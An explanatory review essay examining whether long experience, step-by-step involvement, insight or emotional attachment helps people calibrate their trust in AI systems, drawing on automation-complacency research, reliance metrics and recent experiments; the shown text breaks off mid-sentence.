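# Does closeness to AI make its failures easier to see? The evidence on trust calibration in human-machine teams

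## What the claim says and how trust calibration is measured

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable that system is. The idea comes from the study of industrial automation, where a human operator supervises a machine that is usually right. Researchers now apply it to people who work with artificial intelligence (AI), such as a doctor who reads a scan alongside a diagnostic program, a programmer who hands work to a coding assistant, or anyone who asks a chatbot a question. Each must repeatedly decide whether to accept output that may be wrong.

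People trust automation both too much and too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions much of the later literature borrows, opens with examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. But in paper mills, some operators refused to use automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit.

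One suggestion is that people who work or live closely with an AI system see its failures sooner than outsiders do and are more honest about its limits. This sounds plausible, but it combines several outcomes, and "closeness" can mean quite different things.

### The parts of the claim

The claim has three parts, and each needs its own test.

- *Visibility.* The close user notices errors that a more distant user would miss. An experimenter can plant known errors and count how many people catch.
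- *Adjustment.* Having noticed, the user relies less on the system where it fails and goes on relying on it where it works. The evidence for this is behaviour.
- *Honesty.* The user says accurately what the AI gets wrong, and also what he or she gets wrong. Here a researcher has to compare people's statements with a record of what happened.

A person can gain one of these without the others. A translator may know that a program mistranslates idioms and still use its output (visibility without adjustment). A nurse may ignore an alarm she has learned to distrust and then report in a hospital survey that the system works well.

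A trusting attitude also doesn't determine how many failures a person notices. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while less trusting people caught 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected, and it comes from a single condition, but it is a reason not to assume that people who trust automation will miss its failures.

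Closeness has at least four senses. It can mean *long experience*, as when a taxi driver has used the same navigation app for six years and knows which bridge it always gets wrong. It can mean *involvement in each step*, as when someone planning a holiday has a chatbot propose one booking at a time and approves each before the next. It can mean *insight into how the system works*, as when a student knows that a chatbot writes by predicting likely words, and so expects it to invent a reference now and then. And it can mean *emotional attachment*, as when a widower talks to a companion app every evening and thinks of it as a friend. A person can be close in one sense but not another, since the taxi driver may have no idea how the app computes a route, and the student may have used the chatbot for only a week.

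Lee and See sort the information on which trust rests into *performance* (what the automation does, and how reliably), *process* (how it operates) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). These categories partly match the different senses of closeness. Long experience mostly provides performance information, and involvement in each step provides it in more detail. Insight into the workings is process information. Attachment is closest to purpose, which Lee and See connect with faith and benevolence, the sense that the other party means well. It matches only loosely, since the widower learns nothing about the designers' intentions from his affection for the app. Attachment is the only kind of closeness that can raise trust without adding any information, which is a reason not to group it with the others.

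### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that another party, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the output or letting the machine proceed. They connect the two with a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time affect the steps after trust, so an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but never have time to switch it on.

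People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, treat such cases as proof that trust and reliance are separate constructs, even if they often occur together.

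The standard names for the two ways of relying badly on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use it. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring (usually called complacency) or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. They say disuse is often caused by false alarms, which can result when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If an alarm catches every fault but misfires in 5% of normal hours, and a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, the operator hears about fifty false alarms for each true one and will probably stop listening. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, *abuse*, when designers or managers are responsible because they automated a job without thinking about the person left to supervise it.

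Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, the two match along the diagonal. Above it lies overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it lies distrust, which leads to disuse. A high level of trust therefore doesn't show by itself that a person's trust is well calibrated. Lee and See cite a finding by Riley that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Long experience increased the pilots' trust, but whether they were right to trust the automation more depends on how good it was.

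Lee and See add two finer terms, and the claim about closeness depends heavily on both. *Resolution* is the degree to which trust changes as capability changes. Someone who trusts two transcription programs about equally, when one garbles a word in ten and the other a word in two hundred, has poor resolution. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the car's lane-keeping but not its automatic parking. A driver with high temporal specificity stops trusting the lane-keeping when snow covers the markings. The taxi driver who knows about the bridge has specificity, even if his overall opinion of the app is no better than anyone else's.

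Good average calibration is of little use without specificity. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse yes-or-no decisions made by a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person, knowing this, accepts 80% of its advice at random. The expected share of correct decisions is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, compared with 80% if the person had accepted all of the advice.

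### Counting acceptances and rejections

In the usual experiment, people see a set of cases with known answers and accept or reject the AI's output for each. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong outputs a person accepts, and *under-reliance* is the share of right outputs they reject.

Two hypothetical users work with an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases. User A accepts all 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. User B accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. In this example, a user who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one, and a user who rejects a right answer always ends up wrong.

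| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | Correct decision: A 80, B 60 | Wrong decision: A 15, B 5 |
| User rejects | Wrong decision: A 0, B 20 | Correct decision: A 5, B 15 |
| Error rate | Under-reliance: A 0%, B 25% | Over-reliance: A 75%, B 25% |

A over-relies three times as much as B, yet A makes 85 correct decisions and B makes 75. The AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones four to one, so compared with A, B loses 20 correct decisions by rejecting right answers (left of the table) and gains only 10 by rejecting wrong ones (right of the table). B would have done better by accepting every answer.

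Whether A or B is better calibrated depends on the measure. If the acceptance rate should match the AI's accuracy of 80%, they are equally far off, since A accepts too many answers (95%) and B too few (65%). If calibration means telling right answers from wrong ones, B looks better, accepting right answers 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for A. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance that places a person's accuracy between the worst (0) and best (1) results possible at that person's acceptance rate. A scores 1 because all five answers A rejected were wrong, while B scores 0.75.

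*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three competing tests for "excessive" reliance. Reliance may count as excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is right, when they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or when they give up their own right answer for a wrong suggestion more readily than they give up their own wrong answer for a right one. A fails the first test and passes the second. The third requires knowing what A would have answered alone, which the table does not show.

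A's lead over B also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how accurate the AI is. If a wrong acceptance does *c* times as much harm as a wrong rejection, A's mistakes do 15*c* units of harm and B's do 5*c* + 20, so B does better once *c* exceeds 2, which is easy to imagine in a cancer clinic. B would also do better if the AI were right in fewer than two-thirds of cases and both users kept the same rates of over- and under-reliance. B's accuracy would stay at 75%, while A's would fall below that.

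A single score for "appropriate reliance" can make it look as if people are catching more of the AI's errors when they aren't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance.

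### What the person's first answer adds

Schemmer and colleagues raise a different problem with the table. If a person and an AI independently arrive at the same wrong answer, the person's acceptance counts as over-reliance, although the AI misled nobody. Their remedy is to have people answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. They keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagreed about what was right, and compute two rates:

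- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

If user A's first answer was right for all 20 of the AI's wrong outputs, A switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 15 cases, and relative self-reliance is 5 in 20, or 25%. If A's first answer was right in only 10 cases, including the 5 where A kept it, relative self-reliance is 5 in 10, or 50%. In the other 10, A would have been wrong even without the AI. Over-reliance is 75% under both assumptions.

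Schemmer and colleagues used both rates in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the AI's advice included highlights of the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance was almost unchanged at 69.5%.

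People kept their first answer about seven times in ten, whether it was right (71.9%) or wrong (70.4%). That looks more like stubbornness than discernment, so the paper's reading of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice seems too generous. The two rates are informative only when compared. With the highlights, the switching rates did differ: people switched in 39% of the cases where they should have and in 31% of those where they should not.

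The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. We would expect roughly this result if people had simply become more willing to defer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines separate losses for following the AI too much or too little and for failing to tell the cases apart.

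Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's output. People who have committed to an answer may anchor on it, and many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the output appears. For example, a programmer reviewing generated code usually has no first draft of her own.

People can also rely on an AI without seeing its output first. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with AI systems in tournaments. On some questions the humans answered first, then saw the AI's suggestions and settled on a final answer. On others the AI could answer by itself unless the team had muted it. Muting measures delegation, because teams had to predict how the AI would behave, and 73% of their muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight. The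 rate of under-reliance varied greatly with the cases covered, from 3.9% overall to 64.5% where an AI teammate had agreed with the humans' wrong first answer.

Researchers have not settled on one scheme. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the plain table, ten used the first-answer measures, and two assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was good or harmful. These schemes can give the same behavior conflicting labels. If a person starts out wrong, receives right advice and follows it, this counts as appropriate reliance in the plain table, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the scheme based on influence. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and that few studies followed reliance over time. The measures have thus been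 refined mainly on people who are not close to the system in the sense of having long experience with it.

### When the same behaviour stands for trust and for reliance

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticize researchers for defining calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measuring both in largely the same way, by how often a user goes along with the AI. A typical study varies how trustworthy the system is, checks whether reliance changes accordingly, and draws a conclusion about trust. The position paper makes this point briefly and does not count how many studies it applies to.

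Schoeffer and colleagues also write that many earlier studies treat trust and reliance as interchangeable. Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments, list over-reliance and under-reliance under "objective trust metrics" but note that trust and reliance are different constructs. Scharowski and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, worry that researchers with the same interest will miss or misread each other's results because they chose different measures.

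In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. How often someone accepts advice is therefore a weak guide to how far they trust the system, and vice versa.

If people accept fewer of an AI's answers after a month of use, they may trust it less, but they may also have become better at the task and more sure of themselves, or have more time to check. Acceptance rates therefore measure reliance, and researchers can draw conclusions about trust only if they also ask people about it. Acceptance rates provide no evidence about the honesty part of the claim. A count of rejections is also not enough to show that people see the AI's errors. B in the example above rejected 20 answers that had nothing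 wrong with them, and researchers can tell noticing an error from general suspicion only by asking a question such as "where is the mistake?"

Benk and Sokol argue more broadly that calibration presupposes a known right answer. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm comes in. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated about the path's length, but length was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful when the options and outcomes are known in advance. But they see no fixed standard to calibrate against when these are unknown, or when the AI itself changes what the user wants. Guo, Wu and colleagues would supply a standard by specifying what each outcome is worth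 to the decision-maker. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once somebody has settled what the problem is.

Measuring over-reliance requires a correct answer to compare against, and this requirement is most limiting in studies of emotional attachment. A coding assistant's output can be tested and a navigation app's route can be measured, but when a widower asks his companion app whether to make peace with his sister, there is no answer key for computing a rate of over-reliance. An experimenter can instead ask him factual questions and measure how he handles the app's mistakes on those.

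## Why closeness might help or hurt: the theories

The simplest argument for closeness is that people learn from outcomes. Someone who uses a system every day sees it succeed and fail many times, and should end up knowing how reliable it is. Guo and Yang (2020) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Users can only learn this way if they notice the failures, and much of the case against closeness concerns why they miss them.

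### Learning from successes and failures

Guo and Yang represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds a weight *s* to α, and each failure adds a weight *f* to β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β).

Suppose a new user starts with α = β = 1, so every level of trust is equally likely, and gives each success and each failure a weight of 1. After 19 successes and 1 failure, α is 20 and β is 2, so trust is 20/22, or about 0.91.

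Each new outcome changes trust less as a user gains experience. If the first use succeeds and the second fails, trust drops from 0.67 to 0.50. After 190 successes and 10 failures, one more failure lowers it only from 0.946 to 0.941. This keeps an experienced user from overreacting to a single mistake, but it also makes trust slow to adjust if the system changes. Guo and Yang assume that reliability stays constant. If a software update cut it to 50%, the experienced user's trust would still be about 0.91 after another 20 uses, half of them failures. A newcomer who saw only those 20 outcomes would have a trust of 0.50, matching the system's new reliability.

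Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, who each worked through 100 trials with simulated drones that flagged possible threats. The drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after every trial. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller error than that of two older models. But some people didn't learn this way. Four participants reported very low trust almost throughout, and the trust of some others swung up and down without settling.

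Trust can also settle at the wrong level. In the long run it approaches *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the system's reliability and *s* and *f* are the weights a user gives to successes and failures. This equals *r* only if the two weights are equal, and most participants gave failures more weight. If a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, as in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, a user who sees every outcome of an 80% reliable system ends up with trust of 0.62. Guo and Yang expect that someone who uses a robot many times will probably have better-calibrated trust, but their formula only guarantees that trust will be stable.

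A single trust score also can't represent what the taxi driver knows about his navigation app and the bridge. If the app got 90 of his last 100 routes right and failed on the 10 that crossed the bridge, a single tally would put his trust at 0.89 for every route. Separate tallies would put it at 0.08 for the bridge and 0.99 everywhere else. Understanding how a system works could help people decide which cases to count separately.

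People don't always keep track of each machine's performance separately. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four drones and could check the targets each one identified. Some participants knew that one drone was right only 70% of the time. They checked the other three, which never erred, more often than participants who knew that all four were faultless did. Participants who received no information about performance didn't trust the faulty drone significantly less than the others, so working with it had not been enough for them to single it out.

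### Errors that nobody notices

Guo and Yang assume that the user learns the outcome of each task immediately, which they list as a limitation. In one of their examples, a home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has rescheduled. The person discovers the mistake on arriving at the doctor's office. But someone who gets the wrong date for a treaty from a chatbot may never find out.

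Users who miss errors can underestimate how often a system is wrong. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *v* the share of those errors that the user notices. If the user counts every unnoticed error as a success, the error rate they observe approaches *e* × *v* over time. With *e* = 20% and *v* = 25%, the user comes to believe that the system is wrong 5% of the time.

The 19 successes and 1 failure in the earlier example could have come from this situation, with 16 real successes, 3 unnoticed errors and 1 noticed one. After 20 uses, the user's trust is 0.91, but the curve is still wide, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The true reliability of 0.80 is less than two standard deviations away, so the user hasn't ruled it out. After a thousand uses with the same rates, trust is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.007. The user has become more certain of a wrong figure, and the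 true value is more than 20 standard deviations away.

Long experience increases the number of outcomes but does not by itself change *v*, which is the share of outputs the user checks multiplied by the share of errors the user catches when checking. A user who checks half the outputs and catches half the errors in them has a *v* of 25%. Involvement in each step should raise the share checked. Insight might raise the share caught, if the user learns from it what an error is likely to look like. Expertise in the subject might also raise the share caught, but a person can have it without being close to the AI in any sense.

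Checking can also decline as trust rises. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time, and a user who checks every output catches half the errors. The user sees an error rate of 10%. Reassured, the user checks only half the outputs, and the apparent rate falls to 5%. This seems to justify checking only a quarter, and the apparent rate falls to 2.5%. If the checked outputs were a fair sample and the user divided the errors found by the number of outputs checked rather than the number used, the estimate would stay at 10%, which is still only half the true rate.

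Giving failures more weight than successes partly makes up for missed errors. If each noticed failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, a user who notices about 45% of the errors of an 80% reliable system ends up with a trust of 0.80. This matches the system's reliability, but only because missing some errors and overweighting the rest cancel out, and it doesn't help the user tell which outputs are wrong.

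Rare failures are hard to learn from, even for a user who notices every error. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no error in 100 uses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 1,200 if the user notices only a quarter of errors. The user's estimate of the system's overall reliability may still be good, since 100 successes in a row lead to a trust of 0.99. But someone who has never seen the system fail can't have learned from experience where it fails or what a failure looks like.

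### Why supervising a machine is hard

In the arithmetic so far, *v* is a number that belongs to the user. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to expect that automation itself will lower *v*. The paper is about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. In these systems, a computer does the routine control, and a human operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong.

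The designer automates the process because the human operator is supposedly unreliable, but leaves the operator the tasks that couldn't be automated, which are often the hard ones. The operator also loses practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because it usually means that something is already wrong.

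Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Twenty years of experience may therefore help a person spot the machine's errors if they spent those years doing the task by hand, but may not if they spent them watching the machine. For example, a translator who worked for a decade before using software may be better able to spot its errors than one who has only ever edited its output.

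Watching is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

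An automatic controller can also mask a developing problem by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the problem is too big to control. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge's most general argument applies when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But human judgement was supposed to be inadequate here, so it is unclear which decisions the operator should accept. She calls this "an impossible task". That seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. A person who couldn't have found a bug in a program can often confirm that the fix works by running the program. The argument is stronger for a medical prognosis or a long-term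 forecast, which can't be tested quickly.

Bainbridge's account supports one kind of closeness, involvement in each step. People who control a process by hand build up a picture of its current state, and some arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has no such picture. But Bainbridge notes that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, and may be as bad as anyone at noticing changes in the rest. Involvement also takes effort. She cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

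She is less optimistic about the benefits of knowing how a system works. Operators need to understand the process to deal with an unfamiliar fault, but she expects people who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand little of it and remember less. A student who knows that chatbots predict likely words may therefore struggle to apply that knowledge to a particular paragraph.

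These arguments fit some uses of AI better than others. Bainbridge's operator watches a display where nothing happens, while someone who asks a chatbot ten questions has ten answers to read. A programmer who supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with tools, is closer to the operator, especially if the agent works for an hour and rarely goes wrong.

### When checking less is reasonable

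*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, attributes missed failures to where people direct their attention. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. It occurs when a person has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a programmer who answers messages while an AI agent runs has to type the messages herself, but the agent carries on without her, so her attention goes to the messages. Parasuraman and Manzey extend this account to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately.

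On this account, the programmer could miss the agent's errors even if she felt no special confidence in it. More months with the agent wouldn't help unless they changed where she looks. Involvement might help, because a task she has to do herself demands attention. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation of human performance in which monitoring declines under automation, and returning control to the operator from time to time counteracts the decline. The simulation reproduces effects that experimenters had already found, so it offers a possible explanation of them, not independent evidence.

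Moray and Inagaki (2000) object to the word complacency. To call behaviour complacent, they write, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). They argue that it can be rational to check a reliable machine only rarely. A person who does so will sometimes miss a failure, even if that was the best checking rate available.

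Suppose, for example, that checking an output takes four minutes and an uncaught error takes an hour to repair. If the error rate is 1%, even a perfect check saves only 0.6 minutes of repairs on average, so checking wastes time. At an error rate of 20%, a check that catches only half the errors saves an average of six minutes, more than the four it takes.

But people can only act on the error rate they believe in. The user who notices a quarter of the errors believes the rate is 5%. Even a perfect check would then save only three minutes and take four, so this user would sensibly stop checking, even though the true rate of 20% makes checking worthwhile. After that, only errors that come to light without a check could correct the belief. Moray and Inagaki's reply may therefore show that the user isn't careless, but it doesn't show that the user's trust is calibrated.

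*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* finds instead that the best rate of checking is the same whatever the automation's reliability. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. By this standard, people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred larger penalties. The finding of a single best rate contradicts the idea that reliability always justifies less checking, but it depends on the penalties that the model assigns to each way of dividing attention. A researcher therefore has to defend a choice of penalties before calling anyone complacent.

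### Goodwill between person and machine

These theories explain little about the widower who thinks of his companion app as a friend. The most relevant idea is *relationship equity*, which *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) defines as an emotional resource that predicts the degree of goodwill between two parties. The paper compares it to a bank account, where each positive act adds to the balance and each negative act reduces it. The idea comes partly from research on couples, in which psychologists count positive and negative expressions during a conversation and plot the running difference.

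The balance affects how people interpret what happens next. De Visser and colleagues propose that a breach of trust may do little damage to a relationship with a lot of positive equity, while even a small breach can harm one with negative equity. If the widower has had 200 pleasant evenings with the app and caught it in five factual mistakes, and each evening adds one point and each mistake subtracts one, his balance is 195. A new user with three pleasant evenings and two mistakes has a balance of 1. Another mistake would barely change the widower's balance, but it would reduce the new user's to zero.

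This is similar to how trust stabilises in the Beta model, but the evidence is different. Guo and Yang count how often the machine performs its task correctly, whereas relationship equity also includes jokes, apologies and kind words. Users can therefore feel goodwill towards an app that isn't accurate, and this can then influence how they judge its accuracy.

Goodwill might both help and hurt calibration. De Visser and colleagues list "being able to honestly call each other out" among a team's informal habits. Pointing out an error is less risky in a team with plenty of goodwill, so people may do it more often. But De Visser and colleagues also predict that goodwill reduces the need for formal work agreements, which can specify how closely team members check each other's work. With fewer checks, people would notice fewer errors.

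The argument that goodwill encourages honesty looks weaker for AI systems than the argument that it reduces checking. Goodwill makes it easier to criticise a colleague because it lowers the risk that they will take offence or retaliate. A person who corrects a chatbot faces little risk of either. If people feel obliged to be polite to machines as well, attachment could even discourage criticism. The argument about checking applies even if the machine has no feelings, because it requires only that the person feels comfortable enough to stop looking for errors.

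De Visser and colleagues suggest *trust dampening*, in which the machine lowers people's expectations, for example after a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody noticed. This would help a user whose experience is misleading, but only if the machine can detect its own mistake. They argue that appropriate trust will benefit the team, but they assume that team members are benevolent and sincere. A company that earns more when people use its companion app for longer may have little reason to make the app dampen trust.

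The theory is still largely untested. De Visser and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure trust and offer their predictions as propositions for future experiments. Their later paper on human-AI teams mentions earlier work in which trust in a robot rose with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. That fits the idea that goodwill offsets the effect of errors on trust, but also the simpler explanation that people didn't notice the mistakes.

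In a simulation, a team can have high trust and still perform poorly. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams in which trust falls after failures but communication and transparency can repair it. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust (73.2) and the lowest rate of task success (33.4%), while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust (38.2). No real people took part, and the simulation matched published findings within their margins of error for only four of eight influences on trust, so the results illustrate a possibility but don't estimate how common it is.

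### Predictions for each kind of closeness

The table applies each theory to the four senses of closeness. Some entries are inferences, because few of these authors had all four senses in mind. Involvement in each step has the most support, although it takes time and covers only the steps the person actually examines. The theories disagree most about long experience, which improves calibration if the person notices errors and the system stays the same, but can otherwise strengthen a false belief.

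| Theory | Long experience | Involvement in each step | Insight into the workings | Emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from outcomes | Steadier trust, accurate only if the user notices errors and weighs them correctly | Better calibration if the user checks more outputs | Better calibration if it helps the user recognise errors or count cases separately | No prediction |
| Bainbridge's ironies | Worse monitoring and takeover as skills fade, less so for people who once did the task by hand | Better detection, but only in the parts the person handles | Little benefit without practice | No prediction |
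| Attention account of complacency | No benefit unless it changes where the person looks | Fewer missed errors while the task demands attention | No prediction | No prediction |
| Rational checking | Fewer checks, which is sensible only if the believed error rate is right | Worthwhile where errors are frequent or costly | Checks aimed at the likeliest errors | No prediction |
| Relationship equity | More goodwill if most interactions are positive, and so fewer formal checks | Fewer formal checks as goodwill grows | Better calibration if the machine is open about its limits | Franker correction, or more readiness to excuse errors |

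## Laboratory experiments on repeated use

Laboratory experiments can ensure that people find out about a system's errors. The experimenter has participants use the same system many times in one sitting and tells them after each answer whether the system was right, so they gain in minutes experience that would otherwise take much longer. People do learn under these conditions, fastest when the errors follow a pattern they already expect, but some never pick up a pattern that contradicts their expectations.

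### Early experiments with automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early aviation experiment in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some operators, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, operators with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than the others did. When monitoring was the only task, operators caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

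A machine with constant reliability should be easier to learn about than one whose reliability varies. The operators with the constant routine probably had a better chance of judging it accurately, yet they noticed fewer of its failures.

More of the same experience may not reduce complacency. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that it "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Practice that includes failures is more promising. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The aid failed to raise alarms for some trainees, while others were only told that it might fail.

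The trainees who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, a form of automation bias in which a person overlooks a fault because no alarm sounds. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and they made as many commission errors, the form in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. This was sensible, since missed alarms are weak evidence about the quality of a diagnosis, but a person who has learned to watch for one kind of error may be unprepared for another. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on how trainees treated the diagnoses.

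In other experiments, people had the opposite problem and trusted the machine too little after seeing its errors. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

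The explanation gave people a little insight into how the aid worked, and it raised their trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as evidence that such information improves calibration. An explanation would improve calibration if people had come to distrust a reliable aid, but it could also make them forgive an aid they should distrust.

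Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named a related pattern *algorithm aversion* in 2015. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as people's tendency to stop using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and to penalise an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser. Someone might abandon a navigation app after one wrong turn but keep asking a friend who gets lost just as often.

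Complacency and algorithm aversion can occur in the same person. The operators in the flight simulation were busy and overlooked failures, while the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study saw the failures and overreacted. A user may therefore rely too much on a machine until one of its errors becomes obvious, and then rely on it too little.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

More recent experiments follow the learning trial by trial. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people online for 50 trials, which took about nine minutes. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was correct. They learned immediately whether they were right, and earned a cent each time they were. The colours had equal numbers of dots,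 so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task. In the standard version, it was usually right when its confidence was high. The overconfident AI showed higher confidence throughout, and the underconfident AI showed lower confidence. In the reversed version, the AI tended to be right when its confidence was low.

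| Version | Right judgements, trials 1–10 | Right judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right. By the last ten trials, they made this mistake on only 19% of its wrong answers and recognised 92% of its right ones, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers.

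Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate stated confidence into expected accuracy. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

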